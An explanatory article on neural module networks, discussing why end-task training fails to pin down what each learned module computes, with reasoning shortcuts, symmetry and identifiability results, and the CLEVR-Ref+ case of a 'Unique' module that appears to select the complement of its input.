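# When modules in a neural network learn functions other than the ones they are named for

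## What a modular neural network is and what its module names seem to promise

A modular neural network consists of smaller networks, or modules, each with its own weights, inputs and outputs, and each intended for one operation. Designers usually name a module after that operation, such as "find", "filter" or "count". For each input, the model selects modules from a shared module library, connects them in some order and runs the result. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed the best-known family, neural module networks, for answering questions about images. The (initial) motivation was that different questions can share a step. "Where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" both require locating the dog, so one module that locates dogs could be used for both.

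Much of the appeal of module networks was their legibility. An ordinary deep network gets from picture and question to answer through unlabelled numbers, whereas a module network has a list of named steps, which it is natural to read as an account of how the model reached its answer. That account may be wrong, because training usually rewards only the final answer, and a module can learn to compute something other than its name indicates while the model still performs its task. It may take over its neighbour's step, or appear to select everything it should leave out. Such a module is a repurposed module, meaning that its learned function (what it computes after training) differs from its intended operation.

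### From a sentence to an answer

Take the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a photograph of two dogs, only one of them black. The model has to decide whether the sentence is true. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, from whom the sentence comes, write the computation like this:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

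This expression is the program that determines which modules run and in what order. It runs from the inside out. An object detector first proposes boxes around the things in the photograph. The module `find[dogs]` should then assign each box the probability that it belongs in the module's output. Both dogs should get a value near 1, and the bench and the grass a value near 0. `filter[black]` multiplies each of these values by a learned score for "black" at that box, which should leave only the black dog near 1. In its simplest version, `count` adds up the probabilities, so the first branch should give 2 and the second 1. `equal` then computes the probability that the two counts are the same, Σₖ Pr(a = k) · Pr(b = k), where a and b are the counts and k runs over the possible values. If a is certainly 2 and b certainly 1, every term is zero and the model answers "False".

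Some of these modules are fixed formulas. `equal`, `greater`, `and` and `or`, all from the same model, compute what their names indicate because somebody wrote them that way. Others, including `find`, `filter` and the modules for relations between objects, have weights that training adjusts. Only these learned modules might compute something other than what their names indicate. `count` exists in both fixed and learned versions.

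In a model of this type, a parser turns the sentence into a program, and an executor assembles the modules accordingly and runs them on the image or text. Andreas and colleagues used a ready-made grammatical parser and a few rules that turn the leaves of the parse into modules that locate things and the root into a module that produces the answer. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) replaced the rules with a network that generates the program from the question. For questions about text, *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) constrained the parser by data type, so that it never passes a date to a module that takes a number. If the dataset or its annotators supply the correct program, called the gold program, it can replace the parser's output. Subramanian and colleagues used gold programs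 in their image experiments, which keeps the parser's mistakes separate from those of the modules.

Models also differ in their interface, the form in which one module passes its result to the next, and this determines how much an outsider can interpret. In the dog example, the interface is one probability per box. In Andreas and colleagues' model, it is mostly a heat map over the image. In Johnson and colleagues' model, it is a block of 128 feature maps, each 14 by 14, or about 25,000 numbers with no assigned meaning.

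### Shared modules and a single loss

In the program above, `find[dogs]` occurs twice, and it uses the same weights both times, as it does in every other program that needs dogs. Sharing modules this way lets a fairly small library cover many questions. On a large set of questions about photographs, Andreas and colleagues counted 1,995 distinct modules combined into 66,549 distinct layouts. Sharing was also their main reason to expect that modules would specialise properly. A module that has to be useful in thousands of different programs, all of which mention dogs, would seemingly have to locate dogs.

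End-task training, however, supervises only the final answer. The model runs the program and produces a probability for each possible answer, and a loss measures how little of that probability fell on the correct one. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to the loss, then carries this single error signal back through `equal`, `count`, `filter` and `find`. Each learned module is corrected only through the modules between it and the answer. `find` receives corrections from both branches of this program, and then from a different program on the next question. Training never compares the boxes that `find` selected with the actual dogs, so Gupta and colleagues call each intermediate output a latent decision of the model.

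Training is harder when the parser must also be learned from answers. Gupta and colleagues maximise the sum Σ p(y*|z) · p(z|q) over programs z, where q is the question, y* is the correct answer, p(z|q) is the probability that the parser produces program z, and p(y*|z) is the probability that executing z yields y*. There are far too many programs to enumerate, so they keep only the few that the parser ranks highest. If the parser produces a program that is too short for the question, training still pushes its modules towards the correct answer, and these badly trained modules can then distort the parser's training. To address this, Gupta and colleagues used heuristics to supply programs and some intermediate outputs for 5–10% of the training data.

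Three datasets recur in work on these models. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) has 100,000 synthetic scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and about a million generated questions, each with its gold program. For example, "How many red things are there?" comes with `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2, which has 107,292 examples, each pairing two photographs with a human-written sentence that is true or false of them. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has 96,567 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Answering them requires operations such as addition, counting, sorting or comparison.

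For the DROP-style question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", Gupta and colleagues give the program `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`. Here `find` should mark the field goals in the passage, `filter` should keep those from the second quarter, `find-max-num` should pick the longest, and `relocate` should move from that kick to the kicker.

### The early evidence for transparency

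In their 2015 paper, Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience". Nothing sets up the cat detector to detect cats rather than couches, or the "and" module to compute intersections rather than unions. Both learn their behaviour in training. The paper also reports that the colour detectors and attention modules "behave as expected". It supports this with one worked example, the question of whether there is a red shape above a circle, and an accuracy of 90.6% on a synthetic test where always giving the most common answer scores 63.0%.

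Two years later Johnson and colleagues trained a modular model that reached 96.9% on CLEVR with all 700,000 gold programs and 95.4% with 18,000 of them. The best non-modular model in their comparison reached 73.2%, and human workers reached 92.6%. To examine more directly what the modules had learned, the researchers plotted which regions of the image most affected the answer scores, then swapped one module in the program for another (purple for blue, left for right, "and" for "or"). The answer and the highlighted regions both changed drastically. They concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

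That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The evidence was a set of example pictures, with no count of how often a swap had the expected effect. A swap does show that the "left" and "right" modules differ and that the difference affects the answer, but this would also be true if each module did its own job plus part of the next module's. The pictures also showed the last feature map, after the whole chain had run, not the output of the swapped module.

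Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found that the technique works less well for earlier steps in the chain. When they replaced a final module that identifies colour with one that identifies size, the picture for an earlier step, which located a brown cylinder, also changed, even though that step was the same in both cases.

Their own approach was to change the interface between modules. They defined transparency as the ability to examine each module's intermediate output and understand its behaviour at a high level, and they built modules that pass on an attention mask, a single value between 0 and 1 for each location in the image. They wrote "and" and "or" by hand, as the minimum and maximum of two masks. On 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions, they checked how often the centre of mass of an attended region fell on an object that the module was supposed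 to pick out. The masks covered 86% of the right objects (recall), but only 41% of the attended regions were right (precision), largely because of faint attention on empty background.

Mascharka and colleagues suspected that later modules could ignore the background, so no error signal reached the masks to correct them. A small penalty on attention raised the masks' recall to 0.92 and their precision to 0.90, and finer image features raised these to 0.99 and 0.98. With the penalty alone, precision more than doubled while accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the accuracy score would not have revealed the problem with the masks.

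This is the strongest of the early results, and for CLEVR it is good evidence that modules which select objects by a property can do what their names indicate. But the paper shows only examples for modules that handle spatial relations or look for "the same colour", and the modules that read off or compare properties output feature maps that nobody can inspect by eye. On a variant of CLEVR in which training shows cubes in only four of the eight colours, even the "cube" module missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. It had learned something closer to "cube in a colour that cubes had in training". The model identified shapes with probability 0.90 in familiar colours and 0.22 in unfamiliar ones.

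Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, tested whether people understand such a model better. They showed online workers the intermediate outputs of two versions of their own module network and of MAC, a non-modular network that also attends to image and question over several steps. In the first experiment, workers rated how clear the reasoning was in 200 examples per model, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw 100 correct and 100 failed cases per model, without the final answer, and predicted whether the model had succeeded, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

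| Model | Clarity (1–4) | Success or failure predicted correctly (95% interval) | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, trained with gold programs | 3.47 | 0.545 ± 0.069 | 96.5% |
| Module network, trained without them | 3.33 | 0.625 ± 0.067 | 93.0% |
| MAC (non-modular) | 2.46 | 0.565 ± 0.069 | 98.9% |

Modular structure made the reasoning look clearer to people but helped them much less with prediction. Only for the version without gold programs did their predictions beat chance by more than the margin of error, and its interval overlaps with that of MAC. People were worst at predicting the failures of the version they found clearest, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to imitate the intuitive programs in its training data, and that its layout "may not actually be how it is solving the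 problem". With 200 cases per model this remains a suspicion, but it suggests that people's sense of understanding a model is poor evidence that they understand it.

Researchers still expect transparency from the systems that succeeded the original module networks. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes these successors, ViperGPT and VisProg, in which a language model writes the program and ready-made vision models carry out the steps. In *Explain Before You Answer*, Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) review more than 100 studies of visual reasoning in explicit steps, up to current agent-like models, and list transparency among the main reasons for the approach. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) still credits the original module networks with improved interpretability.

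### Order of steps and content of steps

The word "transparent" covers two claims. The first is that the program shows which steps the model takes and in what order. For a module network this holds by construction, because the executor connects the modules as the program prescribes, so `filter` receives what `find` produced. For photographs, however, Andreas and colleagues combined the module network's answer with that of a second network that read only the question, so the program did not account for everything that went into an answer. Accuracy was 54.8% with the second network and 42.7% without it. Hu and colleagues' model also runs all its modules at every step and takes a weighted average of their results, although after training a single module carries over 98% of the weight on average.

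The other claim is that each step does what its name describes. For a learned module, neither the network's construction nor a high score on the final answers guarantees this. It has to be tested for each module by comparing the module's output with what the intended operation should give. Subramanian and colleagues call the degree of agreement module-wise faithfulness, and they note that in most earlier work, researchers had judged it from a few examples.

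## Why correct answers do not fix what each module computes

Suppose that a model computes its answer in two stages. A module h turns the input x into an intermediate result, and the rest of the model, g, turns that result into the answer g(h(x)). Take any invertible map T, that is, any transformation that some other map T⁻¹ undoes exactly. Now let the module compute T(h(x)) instead, and let the rest of the model apply T⁻¹ before it does its usual work. The answer is then

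`g(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = g(h(x))`

for every possible input, exactly as before. End-task training compares only final answers, so both versions have the same loss, and more data from the same task would not separate them. The module nevertheless computes something different in each.

For modules that select things, an obvious candidate for T is the complement, which replaces every probability p with 1 − p and is its own inverse. In the program for "All the dogs are black", `find[dogs]` would then give the dogs values near 0 and the bench and the grass values near 1. If the photograph has n boxes, a learned `count` could still return the number of dogs by subtracting the sum of these values from n, since n − Σ(1 − pᵢ) = Σpᵢ. The simple version of `count`, which can only add up the values, would return the number of boxes without dogs.

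The argument therefore depends on what comes after the module. A flexible learned module can learn to apply T⁻¹ to its input, but a fixed formula cannot, so T then goes unnoticed only if the formula gives the same result with and without it. If several modules receive the output, each of them must either compensate for T or be unaffected by it. In the dog program, `find[dogs]` also feeds `filter[black]`, which multiplies each value by a score for "black". Under the complement, a dog with a value of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever its score, so the second branch loses the information about which dogs are black, and no later module can recover it. The complement would not work in this program, but it might in others, and researchers have described a trained module that appeared to select the opposite of what it was given.

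With a larger interface, T can be much more complicated than a complement. The modules in Johnson and colleagues' model exchange 128 feature maps, and any invertible mixture of those maps would work if the next module can unmix them.

### One bit from each of two images

A small example shows what sharing a module does and does not achieve. Each input is two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. One shared module reads each image separately and outputs a bit. A fixed rule then computes the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Training uses only the XOR labels. Suppose the true bits are a and b, and the module has learned to output NOT a and NOT b.

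| a | b | a XOR b | (NOT a) XOR (NOT b) | a AND b | (NOT a) AND (NOT b) | NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns are identical, so every answer is right even though the module's reading of every image is wrong. Sharing the module between the two readings doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that both readings flip together.

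Adding a second task that uses the same module, followed by a fixed AND, rules out the negated module, which gives the wrong answer when both bits are 0 and when both are 1. The second task's examples have to include such pairs, because the two AND columns agree where the bits differ. A task whose label is the bit *a* itself would work even better, because the negated module would fail on every row.

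However, a second task does not always help. "Are the two bits the same?" has the opposite answer to XOR in every row, but negating both bits leaves its answer unchanged too. The same is true of the parity of four bits, or of any even number of them, whereas the parity of three bits would change and reveal the negation. One could train the module on a hundred tasks that negation leaves unchanged without determining whether it outputs each bit or its negation. Reuse rules out an alternative function only if at least one task breaks the symmetry, meaning that its answer changes when the module computes that alternative. This qualifies Andreas and colleagues' hope that a module used in thousands of programs would have to specialise properly. It also explains why a module trained on one task is usually less constrained than one trained on several, since fewer answers depend on its output and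 so fewer alternatives produce an error.

This argument requires the AND to be fixed rather than learned. If it were a learned module, it could compute "neither" instead, and "neither NOT a nor NOT b" is the same as "a AND b". Both modules would then have the wrong names, but the model would still be right on both tasks.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, study this problem under the name "reasoning shortcuts". In the models they consider, a neural network extracts concepts from the input, such as "pedestrian" or "the digit 4", and a fixed layer of rules infers the label from those concepts. This corresponds to a module network in which learned modules feed hand-written ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such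 a model predicts labels accurately and in agreement with the rules, but grounds its concepts incorrectly. Grounding a concept means connecting its symbol to the things in the input that it should stand for.

A standard example is a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light, makes the same decisions as a correct one. This is true even if the training data have no errors and contain every combination of lights and pedestrians.

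The confusion matters once somebody uses the concepts for another purpose. The system would explain a stop for a pedestrian as a stop for a red light. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance and added a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there were people in the road. Formal verification would also be less useful, because a proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true doesn't show that it stops for people if `pedestrian` stands for red lights.

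The formal version makes it possible to count shortcuts. Let g now stand for the true concept values of an input, let α be the map from these to the values that the network outputs, and let β be the fixed rule. Then α is a shortcut if it differs from the identity and

`β(α(g)) = β(g)`

for every combination g in the training data. Because β is fixed, the rest of the model cannot undo anything, and α has to be a change to which the rule is indifferent. On the other hand, α need not be invertible. A network could report a red light and nothing else for every scene in which the car should stop, and so lose the distinction between the scenes altogether.

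In the XOR task, a network that reads both images together can map the four true pairs to four output pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Sixteen of these maps always give the right label, and all of those except the identity are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues show that if the network reads each image separately, only one of the 15 shortcuts remains, the double negation. In general, a label that follows from M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of valid maps by Mᴹ. Suppose a version of the driving task has three concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian), and one of the eight combinations permits driving on while the other seven require stopping. An unrestricted network then has 7⁷ = 823,543 maps that yield the right decision, and only one of them gets every concept right.

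### Which tasks and examples remove the alternatives

The number of remaining shortcuts depends on the rules and the training examples as well as the form of the network. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits and learns from their sums. If it has only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can get both sums right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Two more examples of the same task are enough to prevent this. To get 5 + 5 = 10 right, the network must read 5 correctly, and then 4 + 5 = 9 requires it to read 4 correctly. Likewise, 5 + 3 = 8 requires it to read 3 correctly, and then 3 + 2 = 5 requires the correct reading of 2.

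Suppose one instead adds a task that requires the network to determine whether the first digit is greater than the second. The misreading above now fails, because 1 is not greater than 4. But reading 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, with 4 and 5 still misread as 3 and 6, satisfies both tasks. The paper recommends adding the product of the digits and states that only the correct reading gives both the right sum and the right product. This is wrong for these two examples, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The error suggests that shortcuts are hard to spot by inspection, even for experts looking at only four digits. Using the sum, product and comparison together ensures that all four digits are read correctly, because the sum and product determine each pair of numbers and the comparison determines their order.

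When a network applies the same reader to each of k inputs, a test that the overview takes from Wang, Tsamoura and Roth shows whether correct labels guarantee correct concepts. A rule passes, and is called "k-unambiguous", if k copies of one concept always give a different label from k copies of another. With two inputs, addition passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, while XOR fails because both pairs give 0. If the rule passes, the share of misread concepts is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k, so it falls to zero as the label error does. For two inputs this is a square root, so a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of the order of 10%. If the rule fails, a network can have no wrong labels and no correct concepts.

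These guarantees hold only when the rules are given. Many module networks also learn the later steps, which allows joint reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong concepts, wrong rules, or both still produce the right label. These can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. According to Marconato and colleagues, extra tasks and even direct labels for the concepts reduce the number of joint shortcuts but do not eliminate them all, because a network can learn every concept correctly and still combine them by the wrong rule.

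### Shortcuts as symmetries, and the cost of checking

To check in advance whether a set of rules allows more than one way to assign concept labels to a network's outputs, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the outputs as unknowns, the labels as their possible values and the rules as constraints. The rules determine the concepts if exactly one assignment satisfies them. Most of the analysis requires each output to receive a different label.

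In one example, four outputs must receive the labels 0 to 3, one each, so that the first and last sum to 3 and the middle two also sum to 3. Eight solutions satisfy these constraints, but only one is intended. Many arise because the constraints fall into two unconnected groups, so swapping the labels within one pair does not affect the other.

If a solution still satisfies the rules after two labels are swapped throughout, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that a shortcut can also exist when every such swap breaks a rule. In one example, three outputs have labels 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but 0, 1, 2 can rotate to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and both satisfy all the rules. The constraints connect all three outputs here, so connectedness does not guarantee uniqueness either. Finding a general condition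 that guarantees uniqueness remains an open problem.

A particular set of rules can be checked for shortcuts, but the check can take a lot of computation. One example is enough to show that a shortcut exists, but showing that none exists is coNP-complete, so every known method needs something like an exhaustive search in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and finding the smallest set of additional constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

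The search took about half a second or less on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs, though the program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. For XOR with handwritten digits it found exactly one shortcut, and fixing the meaning of one output removed it. The driving task with pedestrians and red lights reached the limit of 10,000. The repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs for that task, so the rules had contributed almost nothing to determining the concepts. The procedure failed on a related driving task. These counts are upper bounds because the researchers encoded only a handful of synthetic examples for the driving tasks, and a full training set would exclude more alternatives.

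Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a problem with the underlying definition of symmetry, which applies one relabelling to all outputs as if they shared a single set of values. Several of the benchmarks mix colours, shapes, materials and sizes. Combining these into one list made 90.91% of the pairs of solutions on one benchmark look unrelated by any symmetry, compared with 0% when each output had its own relabelling. With the single list, the order of the entries in a configuration file also determined which shapes counted as interchangeable.

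Xu used the corrected definition to determine exactly when symmetries account for all the alternatives in rules about yes-or-no concepts. They do if and only if the solutions form an affine coset, a set of bit patterns that can be generated from any member by flipping certain fixed groups of bits in all combinations. The pairs with XOR equal to 1, which are 01 and 10, form a coset because flipping both bits turns one into the other. The three pairs that make the car stop, which are 01, 10 and 11, do not form one because the size of a coset is always a power of two. Confusing pedestrians with red lights exchanges two concepts instead of relabelling the values of each, so this kind of symmetry does not capture it.

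The evidence suggests that training finds these alternatives less often than the counts imply. Xu trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and examined 40,000 combinations of model and example. In 94 of them, the model misread the digits but still gave the right label. In all 94, the label was zero because one digit was zero, so the other could be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors moved with it. At twelve other label values, the theory allowed misreadings that the network could have produced, but none appeared. Independent reading errors would have produced about 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed, so training contributed something beyond chance. The symmetries of a rule show where a module could go wrong unnoticed, but not how often it will.

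### When linear modules specialise

It is harder to determine which solution gradient descent reaches than which solutions fit the data. Exact answers exist mainly for linear networks, in which every layer is a matrix multiplication. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out the complete course of training for such networks on a family of artificial datasets.

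In the simplest illustration, an agent must reach one of eight objects. The input describes the object by three binary features (large or small, square or circle, red or blue) and also gives its position, using a separate indicator for each object. The output is three left or right turns, plus an indicator for the entire memorised route to that object. The turns depend only on the features, so a network can compute them from the features. But because every object has its own indicator, the network can also memorise the turns for each object, or mix the two methods. All of these give identical results on the training data.

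Jarvis and colleagues define systematicity as finding and learning the part of the dataset with lower rank than the whole. Rank is the number of independent directions in the data. The full dataset has rank 8, so a network needs to see all eight objects to learn the complete mapping. The part that maps features to turns has rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to determine it 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A module that learned this part in isolation would very probably handle all eight objects after seeing four of them.

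Networks without modules did not achieve this for any dataset in the family, although the systematic solution was available to them. The mathematics indicates why. A network with one hidden layer computes W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are its weight matrices. During training the product W²W¹ builds up one component at a time, and the component with the largest singular value λ grows fastest. For these datasets that value is

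`λ₁ = √((kₓr² + 2ⁿ)(k_y r² + 2ⁿ)) / 2ⁿ`

where n is the number of binary input features, kₓ and k_y are the numbers of blocks of object-specific indicators in the input and output, and r is their strength. The terms 2ⁿ come from the shared features and the terms with r² from the indicators. Both enter the same component, so a network that learns it picks up general and object-specific information together.

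Modular networks could learn the fully systematic solution only if the modules perfectly separated the low-rank part from the rest. In the example, one module would have to receive only the three features and produce only the three turns. The designer therefore has to know the structure of the task and build it into the connections. Jarvis and colleagues then trained a convolutional network, a standard nonlinear model for images, to label handwritten numbers from 0 to 999, and found that their conclusions still held. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to linear networks, though the parts of this task are still known in advance.

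Specialisation in this sense is also a weaker property than computing what the module's name indicates. The analysis describes the product W²W¹, and for any invertible matrix T, the pair W²T⁻¹ and TW¹ has the same product. A module can therefore be perfectly specialised from input to output while its intermediate values remain arbitrary. If another module takes those values as input, the original ambiguity returns.

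### Up to scaling, up to relabelling

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes a task that requires a network to compute four unrelated functions, each of one input. The network could keep four separate channels, or it could mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. Far more solutions mix the inputs than keep them separate, and ordinary training of a network with three hidden layers of 32 units led to a mixed solution.

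Adding random noise of constant size to the activity of the units did not help. On average such noise acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, a standard device for keeping weights small, and rotating the hidden units leaves this sum unchanged. Mixing therefore costs nothing. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, four separate channels emerged. The corresponding penalty for a network with one hidden layer is proportional to

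`Σ W² |h|^α`

where h is the activity of a hidden unit, W is a weight leading out of it, the sum runs over all such weights, and α sets how strongly the noise depends on activity. Constant noise has α = 0, and separate channels appeared with α = 1 and α = 2. This took enough training data, in an amount that grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task, and it did not work in a linear network.

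Even with separate channels, the scale of the values inside them can remain undetermined. If a unit's activity doubles and its outgoing weights halve, the output stays the same, and for α = 2, so does W²|h|². Knowing what a module computes up to scaling is reassuring only if the sign of the factor is known. A positive factor preserves the order of the values, so the module remains easy to read, but a negative factor reverses it. For example, 1 − p is p multiplied by −1 and shifted by 1.

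*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about reasoning in language models that starts from much richer data. It assumes that a problem statement leads to a hierarchy of hidden choices, which generate the written steps of a solution. Each choice selects a reusable module, either a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, or a routing mechanism, which determines which earlier result to use next. Under certain conditions, the distribution of written solutions determines the hidden choices and the connections between them, up to relabelling each choice's states.

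Intermediate lines help identify what a solver computed when different choices produce different lines. From 2(x + 3) = 14, a solver who divides first writes x + 3 = 7 and one who expands first writes 2x + 6 = 14, so the next line reveals the choice. It also helps if the context leaves only a few plausible options. In 58 + 67, after 8 + 7 = 15, one must write 5 and carry 1. End-task training generally provides no such evidence because the data contain no intermediate lines. Even when the data include those lines, training on a single model solution per problem may hide the cases that would distinguish one module from another. Kong and colleagues show that such solutions are compatible with different underlying distributions. They also show that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, can reveal the missing cases if the model sometimes reaches them and they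 make success more likely.

The theorem concerns what the written solutions determine in principle, but a language model could reproduce their distribution without having any part that corresponds to one of the modules. The remaining relabelling is the same freedom as in the XOR example, because relabelling a two-state choice negates it.

A pure relabelling is easy to repair after training by comparing the module's outputs with a few labelled examples and renaming them to match. For the XOR reader, a single labelled image would be enough. Marconato and colleagues point out that this fails when a network has merged several concepts into one. A network that outputs the pair 00 for two zeros and also for two ones still gets every XOR label right, but renaming can't separate the two cases because their outputs are identical. Preventing such a merger requires intervening during training, for example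 by supplying labels for some of the intermediate outputs.

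## A module that appeared to select the opposite of what it was given

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu et al., 2019) adapted the CLEVR scenes to a new task and trained a module network, IEP-Ref, on it. Most of the network's modules did what their names indicate. The `Unique` module should have passed on the single object that earlier steps had found, but it appeared to select everything except that object.

### A correct mask for every step

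The task replaces questions with referring expressions, phrases that pick out one or more things in a picture. "How many cyan cubes are there?" becomes "The cyan cubes", and the model has to mark those cubes' pixels. Because the scenes are synthetic, a computer can work out which objects should remain after each step of the program without human annotation. The dataset has roughly 700,000 expressions.

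A program starts with `Scene`, which selects all the objects. Six kinds of `Filter` narrow the selection by colour, material, shape, size, order ("the second one from left") or visibility ("partially visible"). `Relate` moves from one object to those on a given side of it, and four `Same` modules move from one object to the others that share its colour, material, shape or size. `Intersect` and `Union` combine two selections, which gives the model AND and OR. None of IEP-Ref's modules was designed to perform NOT, although the original module network of Andreas and colleagues included one intended for negation, `re-attend[not]`.

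`Unique` comes between the description of one object and the `Relate` or `Same` module that starts from that object. In "any other things that are the same size as the partially visible rubber thing", it receives the rubber thing and passes it to `Same`. Its output should therefore be the same selection as its input.

IEP-Ref takes its modules from Johnson and colleagues' model, so the modules pass each other 128 feature maps with no assigned meaning. A final module, `Segment`, turns the last feature maps into a mask, and training compares only this mask with the correct one. The main version runs gold programs, so parser mistakes cannot explain what `Unique` did. Training was also ordinary, since the code that Liu, Liu and colleagues published as *IEP-Ref* trains all the modules together, without removing any or training one in isolation.

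To see what each step had selected, the researchers also attached the trained `Segment` after every intermediate module, which they could do because all the modules produce output of the same shape. This method avoids a weakness of the earlier gradient pictures, which worked backwards from the answer and so depended on later modules. `Segment` receives only the output it is supposed to draw.

### The measured overlaps

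The researchers compared each drawn mask with the correct one by intersection over union (IoU), the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. Identical masks have an IoU of 1, and masks that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. These were the average IoUs on the validation set, going into and coming out of each module:

| Module | IoU going in | IoU coming out |
|---|---|---|
| `Scene` | 1.00 | 0.96 |
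| `Filter` colour | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| `Filter` material | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| `Filter` shape | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| `Filter` size | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| `Filter` visibility | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| `Filter` order | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| `Intersect` | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| `Union` | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| `Unique` | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| `Relate` | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| `Same` colour | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| `Same` material | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| `Same` shape | 0.04 | 0.57 |
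| `Same` size | 0.04 | 0.72 |

Five of the six filters score about 0.9 after their step, which is better evidence than Johnson and colleagues got by swapping modules. If the size filter also did part of the next filter's job, its mask would leave out objects it should keep, and its IoU would fall. The order filter does much worse, but this looks like ordinary failure. Picking the second cube from the left requires a view of the whole scene, and Liu and colleagues found order to be the hardest property for the models they tested.

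`Unique` is different because the model recovers from it. The IoU fell by 0.66 at `Unique`, from 0.69 to almost nothing, whereas a module that merely copied its input would have left it unchanged. After one more module, the masks looked normal again. The recovery was almost complete for `Relate` but patchy for the `Same` modules, and the colour version reached an IoU of only 0.28. Some of that shortfall is probably due to the whole model failing on some of these expressions, since its IoU was 0.65 on expressions with a `Same` step and 0.93 on those with no relation.

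Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that the behaviour of `Unique` most resembled selecting the complement of the object, though it was "far from consistent". The IoU does not establish this, because an exact complement would give 0, but so would an empty mask or a patch of bare floor. A mask covering the entire picture would give 0.03 if the object took up 3% of it. The evidence for a complement is therefore how the masks looked to the researchers, who published three examples of `Unique` and no count of how often the pattern appeared.

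### Preprocessing, recoding or misreading

The researchers conjecture that the network learned to use `Unique` as a preprocessing step for `Relate` and `Same`, but they do not test this. The two other explanations discussed here, the reasons for and against each, and the tests that would distinguish them are inferences from the published design, not claims by Liu and colleagues.

Preprocessing would mean that `Unique` does some of the next module's work. A complement would be useful for that, because the next step often excludes the chosen object. The things to the left of a cube don't include the cube, and "any other things that are the same size" excludes the starting object, so everything except the chosen object is a list of candidates. Distance might be another reason for preprocessing. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes the modules in this family as residual blocks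 with two 3-by-3 convolutions. Each convolution lets a cell of the feature grid receive information from its immediate neighbours, so one module can carry information about the chosen object only two cells, on a grid 20 cells wide. If `Unique` began to spread that information, the next module could carry it further, though the gain may be small because the image features already combine information from a wide area. However, `Unique` does not receive the rest of the program, so its preprocessing would have to help whether `Relate` or `Same` comes next.

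The second possibility is that `Unique` applies an invertible recoding, the change T from the previous section, which later modules undo. It would still pass on the right object, but encoded in its own way. The modules that receive its output are all learned and of only a few kinds, so they could adapt to almost any encoding. Because a residual block adds its input to whatever it computes, `Unique` could have left the selection unchanged by computing zeros, but training did not reward it for doing so.

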